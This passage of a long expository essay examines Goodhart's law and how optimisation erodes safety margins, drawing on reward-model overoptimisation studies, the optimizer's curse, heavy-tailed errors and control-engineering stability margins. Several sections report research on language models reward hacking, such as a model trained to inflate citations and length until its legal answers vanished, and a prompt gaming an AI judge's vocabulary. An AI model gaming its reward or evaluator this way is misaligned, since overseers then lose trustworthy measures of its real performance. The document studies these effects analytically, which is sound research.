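Gao and colleagues used language models from the GPT-3 family to measure how the goal changes as a proxy is optimised further and further. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then select or train for answers that it scores highly. Since human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced them with the preferences of a large reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models on those preferences, and then optimised for the smaller models' scores. In this experiment, the large model's score is the goal and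 the smaller model's score is the proxy.

They optimised for the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They measured how far each method moves from the *base distribution*, the behaviour before any selection for the proxy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n they calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n. The distance d in their formulas is the square root of the KL divergence.

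For best-of-n sampling, the goal followed the curve

goal score = d(a − bd),

with the base model's average score set to zero. The number a determines how quickly the goal improves at first, and b determines how strongly it bends down. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results for n up to 1,000, which is a distance of about 2.4. They then tested it with n up to 60,000, or a distance of about 3.2, and it predicted the new results well.

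This example uses invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.1 and a requirement of 2 to show what the curve means for a margin.

| Distance d | Goal score | Margin over 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| 2.76 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 7.24 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | −2.0 |

The system meets its requirement from d = 2.76 to d = 7.24. More optimisation widens the margin until d = 5 and then narrows it, and at d = 10 the system is no better than the base model. These values show only the shape of the curve, since best-of-n sampling would need about 200 billion answers to reach d = 5.

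A comfortable margin and a rising proxy don't show which side of the peak a system is on. The margin is 0.4 at both d = 4 and d = 6, but further pressure helps at d = 4 and hurts at d = 6.

A better proxy widens the safe range. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had smaller values of b. Halving b to 0.05 in the example would move the peak to d = 10, and the system would meet its requirement from about d = 2.3 to d = 17.7. A larger language model didn't have the same effect. The 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimisation, but its score on the goal peaked at almost the same distance. This is limited evidence that starting with better answers doesn't postpone the decline, since the comparison covered only two sizes.

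Reinforcement learning produced a slightly different curve, d(a − b log d), and both the improvement and the decline happened over a much larger distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, so the pattern doesn't depend on an explicit proxy score. The goal there was the model's win rate as judged by GPT-4, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Gao and colleagues also found that training the reward model on more data gave better results and less decline, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they did not identify a law for the amount of data.

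Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the extremal effect, because the simple noise described earlier could not have made the goal fall. They didn't expect their models to be capable enough for the adversarial effect, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones. Their experiment also leaves out any difference between the large reward model's scores and what people want, so a measured peak may not be the point where results are best for human users.

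### Curves of other shapes

Optimising a proxy doesn't have to make the goal rise and then fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy that overstates the goal by the same amount everywhere still ranks every option correctly, so selecting for it does no harm. Wahi also describes a case in which a changed prompt used the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred. The judge's pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

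Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four patterns for best-of-n sampling and related methods. They rank all possible answers by proxy score and look at how true quality changes with rank at the bottom and top.

| Pattern | Quality at the bottom of the ranking | Quality at the top | What more pressure does to a margin |
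|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with rank | Rises with rank | Widens it |
| Reward hacking | Rises with rank | Falls with rank | Widens it, then consumes it |
| "Reward grokking" | Falls with rank | Rises with rank | Shrinks it, then rebuilds it |
| Immediate decline | Falls with rank | Falls with rank | Shrinks it from the start |

In the third pattern, anyone who stops as soon as results get worse misses the recovery that further optimisation would have brought. Continuing is also risky, because a system with a modest margin could fall below its requirement before results recover.

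Khalaf and colleagues argue that, under their assumptions, expected true quality can change direction at most once as optimisation increases. That seems too strong. Suppose an answer's rank on the proxy is u, from 0 to 1, and its true quality is 28u − 50u² + 26u³. Quality rises with rank at both ends, so under their classification it should improve steadily with more optimisation. The average of uᵏ for the best of n answers is n/(n + k), so expected quality is 3.83 for a single answer, 4.07 for the best of 2, 3.79 for the best of 10 and almost 4 for a very large n. If the requirement is 3.8, the system meets it with one or two answers, misses it with 10 and meets it again when n is very large.

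Their experiments show that even a small flaw in the proxy can matter. In one, they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy agree with the goal except among the top-scoring answers, where they reversed the relation. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, a more cautious way of choosing gave results about 10% better than always taking the highest score, once there were around 50 samples to choose from. The chance that at least one sample comes from the top 5% is 92% with 50 samples but only 5% with one, so the flaw would rarely show up in ordinary use.

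How often the goal rises and then falls depends on the system. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated goals and proxies that differed from them by varying amounts. The goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real AI systems. But it shows that continuing past the target doesn't always cause a decline.

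A training run in *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) comes closest to the pattern of immediate decline. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length but not for correct answers. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with an answer in the required form fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

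The mechanism resembles the omitted-features model. The language model could write at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and its instructions told it to put the answer last. The reward for length kept increasing beyond what would fit. Responses grew from an average of 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, and the answer line, which earned no reward, no longer fitted. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model had learned to avoid answering or the limit simply cut its answers off. They suggest repeating the test with a higher limit.

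It is also unclear whether the model became worse at law. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.6% before training to 65.7% after, but it answered only about 35 questions after training. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the same figure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, with only five questions answered after training and one of those correct. Accuracy on this smaller set was 50.0% after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44.0% after 30 and 33.3% after 45. Sahoo and Shenk used one model and one random seed.

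The run shows how badly an incomplete proxy can damage performance, but the model had no margin to lose. It started at chance on two-choice questions and did not improve in the early tests. A more direct test would start with a model that comfortably exceeds a chosen standard and record how long it stays above that standard.

### Stopping in time

If the goal rises before it falls, stopping at the right moment avoids the loss. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop from the geometry of reinforcement learning. They represent an agent's behaviour as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a shape with flat faces, and a reward corresponds to a direction of movement. If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the goal's, moving straight along it improves both. Once training reaches a face, it has to move along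 that face, which may lead away from the goal. Reaching a face has much the same effect as running out of slack in Neth's example.

Suppose the developer knows the goal lies within some angle θ of the proxy. If the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy, it could be as much as φ + θ away from the goal, so the goal is certain to improve only if φ + θ is less than 90°. The developer can't see the goal, but can see how much the proxy gains for each unit of movement. This rate, as a share of its maximum, is cos φ, which is greater than sin θ exactly when φ + θ is below 90°. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as the proxy's rate of gain falls below sin θ times its maximum. With θ at 30°, training stops when the proxy is improving at less than half its maximum rate. With θ at 10°, it can continue until the rate drops to about 17% of the maximum.

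In the simulated worlds, this rule prevented the decline every time. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of the world, because it stops when any goal within the angle might start to fall, and the actual goal is usually not the one that would. If a system has already met its requirement, the lost reward comes out of the surplus, and preventing the decline may be worth it. But the rule doesn't take a requirement into account, so it can also stop a system before the requirement is met.

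Knowing θ is difficult. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the way the developer built the proxy, or from expensive expert judgements of the true goal. If the estimate is too high, training stops earlier than it needs to. If it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case performance on the true goal declines as much as it would with no stopping rule.

Other methods require different information. Gao and colleagues tried penalising the language model for moving away from its base distribution and found that this worked like stopping early. The developer still has to choose the size of the penalty. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, a procedure that finds the number of samples at which the true score peaks. It needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, but only once. A developer with a requirement could use the same data to find which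 numbers of samples meet it.

The developer could change the proxy instead of stopping for good. According to Neth, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the process reaches the best state, given Compactness, if the proxy always covers the features to which the goal is currently most and least sensitive and the other features stay fixed. Resources then move from the features that matter least to those that matter most. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on the goal, and that someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

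He prefers what he calls "chill optimization", which means building the best proxy available and starting to optimise it. If performance on the goal begins to fall, the optimiser stops, tries to build a better proxy and begins again. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, not a measure of how much. It doesn't guarantee the best result, and it can't prevent an initial loss if the first step does harm.

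Even the direction of change can be hard to judge. Neth notes that the effects of optimisation may take time to appear, and that the goal may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, while the optimisation is still helping. A margin makes a late reaction less harmful. In the example that starts at (3, 3), suppose that someone checks the total each time x rises by 0.5. The total is 6 at the start, 6.5 at the second check and 6 at the third, when the decline first becomes visible. There is still time to stop if the requirement is 5, but if it is 6.2, the total has already fallen short after passing the second check.

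## Whether the measured margin is real

Suppose Alice has a meeting in three hours, and Bob asks 30 taxi firms how long her trip will take. Every taxi would take 90 minutes, but each firm's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The lowest of the 30 estimates will be about 70 minutes on average. If Bob books that firm, he will expect Alice to have about 110 minutes to spare, but she will have 90. Bob caused this 20-minute error by picking the lowest estimate, since no firm exaggerated on purpose. The error hardly matters when the meeting is three hours away. If Alice had to be there in 80 minutes, Bob would expect a margin of 10 minutes, but she would arrive 10 minutes late.

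### Why the chosen option disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Even when the errors in each option's estimate average zero, the highest estimate is too high on average, because an upward error helps an option come first. Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation in which all options are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is, on average, about 0.85 too high with three options and about 2 too high with 30.

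The optimizer's curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest, because that option can win without luck. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction showing that the curse weakens more slowly than they first reported. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation of the error apart, the winner's estimate is on average 0.54 standard deviations too high, rather than the 0.22 first reported, and the best option wins 73% of the time. If they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. A long search often ends by comparing close competitors, where the curse is strongest.

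*Embedded Agency* treats the optimiser's curse as another name for the regressional effect, in which a proxy is the goal plus some noise. Its example is a basketball team chosen by height alone. Choosing this way makes some sense because taller players tend to be better, but that trend will be weaker among the selected players.

A choice can be right even when the estimate of its value is wrong. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes this point about decisions with several stages. Picking the option that looks better at each stage can be the right policy, but adding up the estimates for those options overstates the value of the whole plan.

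Choosing the option with the highest estimate can be a mistake when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A reader of Muehlhauser's post imagined ten labelled boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled 50, which is almost exactly right. The other nine have very unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60, and each contains 45 coins. Someone who needs 48 coins would see a margin of 12 on the box labelled 60, but that box is 3 coins short, while the box labelled 50 has a real margin of about 2.

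### A worked example

Suppose an option's true value and its measurement error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is their sum, and an option meets the requirement if its true value is at least 1.

Since quality and luck vary equally, each accounts for half of a high score on average. An option that scores 1.5 therefore has an expected true value of 0.75, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. The chance that its true value reaches 1 is about 36%.

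| Score | Measured margin | Expected true value | Expected true margin | Chance of meeting the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 36% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 76% |
| 4.33 | 3.33 | 2.16 | 1.16 | 95% |

A score of 1.5 is still good news, because an option picked at random has only a 16% chance of meeting the requirement, but the score isn't evidence of a surplus.

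In the example, the best of 10 options has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The overestimate more than doubles, but the true margin over the goal of 1 grows from 0.09 to 1.29. The right response is therefore to discount the measured margin rather than to select less.

The discount also depends only on the score. If the assumptions about the pool of options are correct, an option that scores 1.5 has an expected true value of 0.75, whether it was the first Bob tried or the best of a thousand. Searching longer raises the overestimate only because it produces higher scores.

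Stuart Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion in *All I know is Goodhart*, a post about an agent that knows its proxy differs from the goal but not how. If every possible difference is as likely as its opposite, the differences cancel out, and the agent does best in expectation by maximising the proxy. The answer changes if the agent also knows that maximising the proxy is worse than some default behaviour, because the differences are then no longer symmetrical. One reader objected that the agent might find another way to get a high score that is just as harmful. Stopping is justified only if there is some reason to think that high scores come with bad results, and uncertainty about the error is not enough.

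### When extreme scores are mostly error

One such reason is the shape of the error distribution. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Bell curves have light tails. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study several combinations of goal and error to see how much the tails matter.

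In the paper's first case, the true value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution. Once the lowest accepted score passes 1, raising it further does not change the average true value. If the average error is 0.2, the average true value stays at 0.81. With a requirement of 0.7, the true margin therefore stays at 0.11 while the measured margin grows without limit.

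Raising the cut-off lowers the true value achieved if the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose the error is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability (0.1/x)³. The proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.96, which looks excellent. But for any cut-off m of at least 1.1, the average true value of the accepted options is m/(2m − 1), which falls as m rises.

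| Lowest score accepted | Share of options accepted | Average true value | Margin over 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 5% | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 1 in 14,000 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

A score of 1.1 is hard to reach without a high true value. To reach a cut-off of 3, a perfect option needs an error of at least 2 and a worthless one needs an error of at least 3, so the worthless option is about 30% as likely to pass as the perfect one. At a cut-off of 100, it is 97% as likely. As the cut-off rises, the average true value of the options that pass returns to 0.5, the average without selection.

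El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough limit, that if the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, accepting a smaller share of options than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. The limit is about half of all options at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Safely taking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is only a guide, since it gives 30% for the example above, where the average true value peaks when about 8% of options pass. They also find that when the goal follows a power law too, true value starts to decline only under much stricter selection. If the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy even becomes more reliable at high scores, because an extreme score then usually comes from an exceptionally good option.

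Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version of the return to average. They assume that the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, and that the true value has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail. They note that accepting everything above a cut-off could describe a satisficing agent that picks an acceptable action at random. Satisficing therefore doesn't protect against the problem if the cut-off is so high that most actions pass it because of error.

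If measurement errors are independent of the options' true values, a better option needs less luck to pass any given cut-off, so selection can never bring the average true value below that of the whole pool. Such errors can remove all the benefit of selecting, but if the average option in the pool meets the requirement, the average selected option will too.

### When worse options get luckier errors

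That protection disappears if the error depends on the true value, though Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the dependence does little harm if goal and error follow a joint normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error, since the expected goal then keeps rising with the score. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur mainly when the goal is near zero, its lowest possible value. In that case the average goal falls towards zero as the cut-off rises, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. In one version, doubling an already high cut-off reduces the average goal to about a quarter of its previous value.

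In a worse example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error averages zero and has the same variance for every option, but its tail is thicker for worse options. Selecting harder then makes the average true value fall without limit. A developer could carefully measure the error's average and variance and still not see this coming.

Light tails don't rule out trouble either. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give an example where true values follow a normal distribution, options with true values between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors, and all other options are measured exactly. They say that the average true value of options measured above a cut-off tends to 0 as the cut-off rises. It should tend to 1, because among the options with errors, those with true values closest to 1 need the smallest errors to pass the cut-off. Their main point still holds, since the average would grow without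 limit if the errors were independent of the true values.

It isn't clear which of these cases describes real AI systems. Kwa and colleagues used two open-source reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 responses from a chat model, and also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The scores seemed to have light tails, though one set was ambiguous and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. If the tails were light and the errors were independent of true value, more optimisation should have kept increasing true value, yet Gao and colleagues saw it decline in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors and true value are not independent.

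A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how large the gap between a proxy and the goal can become. A recommendation system suggests content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best setting for the goal scored 56,539 on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present this as strong evidence about real systems, but in their simulation a huge margin on the proxy would have been almost no evidence of a margin on the goal.

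Even a system that has hardly changed can have a false margin. Suppose one answer in a thousand gets a mistaken score of 1,000 and the others stay as they were. The average score rises by 1, though the answers are no better. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores have a heavy tail, some change of this kind can raise the average by any amount while keeping the system arbitrarily close to its base distribution. They don't claim that training will find such a change, but a developer who reports a margin in the average score should check whether a few answers account for it.

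### Measuring again

The simplest check is to measure the chosen option again, with a measurement that played no part in choosing it. In the worked example, an option that scored 1.5 will score 0.75 on average the second time. The drop is larger with the power-law errors, where options that scored above 3 will average about 0.75 on a new test, because a very large error is unlikely to happen twice.

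A fresh score has no bias from selection, but it still contains noise. Even an option with a true value of 0 has a 16% chance of scoring at least 1 on the second measurement. Combining the two scores is better than relying on either alone. Under the assumptions of the worked example, the best estimate is their sum divided by three, so scores of 1.5 and 1.2 give an estimate of 0.9, which is below the requirement.

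For a second test to expose a false margin, its error also has to be independent of the first test's error. If an AI judge gives higher scores to answers that use a certain vocabulary, as in Wahi's example, it will do the same with new answers, and the false margin will appear again. A different judge or a direct check of the goal would be more informative.

Gao and colleagues consider a more thorough remedy for language models: periodically collecting fresh human feedback and training a new reward model on it. To estimate the effect, they assume that their curve for reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d), keeps the same coefficients in every round and that the distances d add up across rounds. Under these assumptions, splitting the training into k rounds raises the final goal score by bd log k. This offsets part of the decline but does not change the a term, which includes the loss from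 ordinary noise, and the new feedback is noisy too.

### Why a held-out test wears out

Developers often hold some questions out of training so they can test the finished system on material it hasn't seen. Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting, where a system does well on its training examples but not on new ones, is a special case of Goodhart's law. The proxy is the score on a finite set of examples, and the goal includes performance on all the others. The same problem arises if developers use the held-out questions to choose between systems.

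Suppose a system answers 80% of all possible questions correctly and the requirement is 82%. On a test of 400 questions, its score will have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. It has about a 16% chance of passing by luck, so a single test will usually reveal the problem. Now suppose the developers respond to each failure by adjusting the system and running the same test again. If 20 versions are all still 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 97%. The best of them will score nearly 84% on average, so it will appear to exceed the requirement by almost 2 points when it actually falls 2 points short.

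In practice, the errors would be partly shared, because all the versions answer the same questions. This narrows the gap between the luckiest version and the rest, so the inflation would be smaller, but it would not disappear unless the versions got exactly the same questions right.

This can happen even if nobody trains on the test or looks at the questions, because keeping the version with the highest score also selects for luck on those 400 questions. A second held-out test solves the problem if the developers use it once, on the version they have already chosen. If they try another version whenever the result is bad, they start selecting on that test too. A larger test can be reused more times before luck becomes a problem. With 40,000 questions, the standard deviation would be 0.2 points, and the chance of passing by luck would be negligible even after thousands of independent attempts.

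### Shrinking the estimate

Without a new measurement, the developer can still adjust the old one. Smith and Winkler recommend starting with a *prior*, a description of how true values vary among options of this kind, and combining it with the estimates using Bayes' rule. The developer then ranks the options by their adjusted values. In the normal case, this means pulling each score towards the average. The share of the distance that remains is

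variance of the true value / (variance of the true value + variance of the error).

This share is a half in the worked example. If the error variance were 0.25, the share would be 0.8, and a score of 1.5 would mean an expected value of 1.2, a real surplus. With an error variance of 3, the share would be a quarter and the expected value about 0.38. The same measured margin of 0.5 can therefore reflect a real surplus or none, depending on how accurate the measurement is.

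Several readers of Muehlhauser's post asked where the prior should come from. One argued that the method only produces a new set of estimates that may be just as wrong. This objection is serious when an option is unlike anything the developer has seen, because there are no obvious similar options to compare it with. When there are many similar options, the developer can estimate much of the prior from the data. If each option is scored twice with independent errors, and true values and errors are normally distributed, the correlation between the two sets of scores estimates what share of a score's distance from the average to keep. But this corrects only for errors that differ between the two measurements, so a flaw that affects both will look like true value.

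### How much margin to ask for

A developer can also require a higher score from the start. In the worked example, 95% confidence that the true value is at least 1 requires a score of about 4.33, and only about one option in 900 scores that high. Averaging four independent measurements of each option would reduce the error's variance to 0.25 and the required score to 2.17, which about one option in 38 would reach. The developer would then need about 150 measurements on average to find a suitable option, compared with 900 when measuring each option once.

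With heavy-tailed errors, requiring a higher score can lower the true value. In the power-law example, raising the cut-off from 1.1 to 2 for added safety reduced the average true value from 0.92 to 0.67. An implausibly large margin is then a reason to suspect the measurement. The developer should retest an option with such a margin before relying on it, or prefer one with a more ordinary score.

Combining several measures can help, depending on how they are combined. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that averaging independent measures reduces the variance of the error but leaves the average with a tail as heavy as the worst measure's. If the requirement is 1, a system with scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 9 appears to pass comfortably on the average, 3.4, but clearly fails on the median, 0.7. The median protects well against one wild score, but not against two measures that make the same mistake.

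## What a margin protects against, and how more performance uses it up

Even an accurately measured margin protects against some problems and not others. Alice's 90 spare minutes will cover a traffic jam but not a crash, and a driver who speeds gives her more spare time while making a crash more likely. Control engineering is the study of systems, such as thermostats, that correct their own errors. The commenter on *Don't Over-Optimize Things* who drew the parallel with this field called its trade-off between performance and stability "an iron law". If the commenter is right, speeding up a system that is already fast enough makes it less stable for no benefit.

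### Speeding up a loop with a delay

Suppose a controller uses a motor to turn a camera towards a target angle. It sets the speed to K times the remaining gap, so with K = 5 and a gap of 10° the camera turns at 50° per second. The controller's measurement of the angle is always 0.1 seconds old. If K is too high, the camera passes the target before the measurement shows that it has arrived, then swings back and overshoots again.

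Engineers use two numbers to describe how far such a loop is from instability. The *gain margin* is the factor by which K can rise before the swings stop dying away. The *phase margin* is the extra lag the loop can take before the same thing happens, expressed as an angle where 360° is one full cycle.

In a steady swing, the camera's angle lags the motor's speed by a quarter of a cycle, or 90°. The old measurement adds a lag of 0.1ω radians, where ω is the swing's frequency in radians per second. The total lag reaches 180° at ω = 15.7, where each correction arrives half a cycle late and reinforces the swing. Each trip round the loop multiplies the swing's size by K/ω, so a swing at this frequency sustains itself if K is also 15.7, and the gain margin is 15.7/K. At lower gains, a swing keeps its size at ω = K. The phase margin is how much more lag would bring the total to 180° at that frequency,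 which is 90° minus 0.1K radians.

The table shows how the camera responds when the target angle suddenly changes.

| K | First reaches the target | Overshoot | Stays within 5% after | Gain margin | Phase margin | Extra delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Never quite | None | 0.86 s | 6.28 | 76° | 0.53 s |
| 5 | 0.27 s | 4% | 0.24 s | 3.14 | 61° | 0.21 s |
| 10 | 0.10 s | 50% | 0.93 s | 1.57 | 33° | 0.06 s |
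| 15 | 0.07 s | 100% | About 9 s | 1.05 | 4° | 0.005 s |

If the camera has to reach its target within half a second, K = 5 is already fast enough. Doubling K saves 0.17 seconds, which isn't needed, but it halves the gain margin and reduces the extra delay the loop can tolerate by almost three-quarters.

If the camera must also settle within half a second, K = 10 fails, because the camera overshoots by half the distance and takes 0.93 seconds to settle. An engineer who looked only at the time of first arrival would see an improvement in every row of the table.

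### How far the iron law holds

Real loops have some delay, and the camera loop becomes unstable once its total delay reaches 1.57/K seconds. Raising K makes the loop faster but reduces the delay it can tolerate. Phase and gain margins calculated without delay don't show this reduction, because they are 90° and unlimited at every value of K.

The trade-off also depends on the equipment staying the same. If a better sensor cuts the delay to 0.05 seconds, the loop with K = 10 responds twice as fast as the original loop with K = 5 and has the same gain and phase margins, though it tolerates only half as much extra delay.

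The commenter's example is a controller that also reacts to how quickly the temperature is changing, which makes it more responsive and less stable. But reacting to the rate of change can also make a system more stable. If a controller pushes a frictionless cart towards a target with a force proportional to the gap, the cart swings back and forth forever. Adding a second force that opposes the cart's speed makes it settle.

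A theorem by the American engineer Hendrik Bode comes closest to an iron law. In a loop with a delay, like the camera's, suppressing disturbances more strongly at some frequencies amplifies them at others. A good designer can choose where the amplification occurs but can't remove it. The commenter is also right that complicated controllers often rely on assumptions about the physical world for their performance, and can become unstable when those assumptions are wrong.

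### An optimal controller with almost no margin

A famous example of this is linear-quadratic control, in which the engineer calculates the controller that minimises the total of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. If the controller can measure every variable in the system, it always has a phase margin of at least 60°, and its gain can fall by half or rise without limit without making the system unstable.

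The controller usually has to estimate some variables from noisy measurements, so engineers add a Kalman filter, which produces the best estimates if the model of the system is correct. The combination of controller and filter is called LQG control. In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) showed that no margins are guaranteed to survive the addition of the filter.

Doyle proved this with an unstable system of two variables. The engineer chooses a number q, which sets how heavily the cost counts deviations compared with control effort, and the model includes random disturbances of strength σ. The filter also assumes that the controller's commands affect the system with a gain of exactly 1. Doyle calculated two quantities,

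f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ),

and showed that the loop becomes unstable if the true gain exceeds 1 by 1/(df). Even when q and σ are close to zero, this is an error of only 6.25%. If both are 60, then d and f are both 10 and an error of 1% is enough. If both are 9,600, the limit is 0.01%. Errors in the other direction can be just as dangerous.

The margins shrink as the engineer puts more weight on keeping deviations small. Doyle noted that engineers had often treated this change as a rough way to make a controller less sensitive to error.

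The controller is optimal for the stated cost, but the calculation ignores errors in the model. These errors resemble the omitted features that an optimiser drives to their minimum, but leaving them out doesn't always do harm. The version that measures everything also leaves them out and still has good margins. Doyle's example shows that optimality alone is no evidence of a margin, though not that every LQG controller is fragile. He concluded that designers had to test each controller separately.

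Even the guaranteed margins can be misleading, because they can improve while the loop becomes less tolerant of delay. If Doyle's controller could measure both variables, raising q from 1 to 1,000 would increase the phase margin from 62° to 87°. The gain could fall to 6% of its assumed value before the loop became unstable, instead of 47%. But the delay the loop could tolerate would fall from 0.27 to 0.045 seconds, if the model measures time in seconds.

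Doyle proposed giving up some of the filter's accuracy by designing it for more noise than the system really has. He and Gunter Stein developed the idea the following year. Robust control went further by making model error part of the design problem. The engineer specifies how far the real system might differ from the model, then looks for a controller that performs acceptably, or as well as possible, in the worst case within that range.

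### What a safety factor covers

The commenter compared stability margins to the safety factor in construction, which is the load a structure can bear divided by the load engineers expect. The commenter's example was a bridge with a safety factor of 5. Such a bridge could bear 500 tonnes if the heaviest expected load were 100. The surplus covers unusually heavy traffic, weak steel and mistakes in the calculations.

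The bridge's surplus strength directly protects it against overload, whereas the camera's surplus speed does not protect it from a longer delay. But the bridge's owners can use up their margin too, by admitting heavier traffic. If they allow up to 250 tonnes, the safety factor falls to 2, even though the structure hasn't changed.

A larger safety factor also doesn't always mean a safer structure, because some loads are harder to predict than others. Suppose the load forecast for the first bridge could easily be wrong by 200 tonnes. The bridge's surplus of 400 tonnes is twice that error. A second bridge has the same expected load of 100 tonnes but can bear only 300, so its safety factor is 3. Its forecast is rarely wrong by more than 40 tonnes, though, so its surplus of 200 tonnes is five times that error.

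### Choosing the option that tolerates the largest error

Yakov Ben-Haim has built a general method of decision-making on comparisons of this kind. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) calls it *robust satisficing*. The chooser decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that still achieves it under the widest range of errors and surprises. Someone who needs $1 million for retirement would pick the investment plan that reaches that amount under the widest range of conditions, even if another plan has a higher expected return.

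This differs from Simon's satisficing, which saves the effort of looking for something better. A robust satisficer may compare every option, and tries to maximise the amount of error the choice can tolerate. Schwartz and his co-authors think the method is most useful when nobody can attach meaningful probabilities to the possible outcomes. They also suggest it for choosing between options that look about equally good, such as several excellent colleges, since these may differ greatly in how well they turn out if something goes wrong.

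Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, gives a formula for simple cases. When higher values are better, it amounts to

robustness = (estimated value − requirement) / error scale.

The error scale describes how uncertain the estimate is compared with the estimates for other options. A robustness of 2 means the true value can fall short of the estimate by up to twice the error scale and still meet the requirement.

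Suppose option A has an estimated value of 100 and an error scale of 20, and option B has an estimated value of 90 and an error scale of 5.

| Requirement | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | More robust option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.5 | 4 | B |
| 80 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 86.7 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Equal |
| 88 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
| 95 | 0.25 | Fails | A |

A maximiser chooses A whatever the requirement is. At a requirement of 80, a robust satisficer chooses B, giving up 10 points of estimated value because B tolerates twice as much error relative to its scale. Above about 86.7, it chooses A, because B has too little surplus left over the requirement. Ben-Haim proves that such a reversal occurs exactly when the option with the better estimate is also more sensitive to error.

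If the requirement is set at A's full estimated value of 100, the formula gives A a robustness of zero, so any error in the wrong direction means failure.

Robust satisficing can lead to a different choice from the worst-case approach of robust control. Suppose the requirement is 88 and errors can't exceed one error scale. The worst outcome is 80 for A and 85 for B, so a worst-case planner chooses B, although 85 still falls short. A robust satisficer chooses A, which meets the requirement over a wider range of errors. Ben-Haim adds that a worst-case planner has to know how large the errors can be, which is often what people know least reliably. Robust satisficing doesn't require that number, but without it the chooser can't judge whether a robustness of 2 is enough.

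### Who decides the error scales

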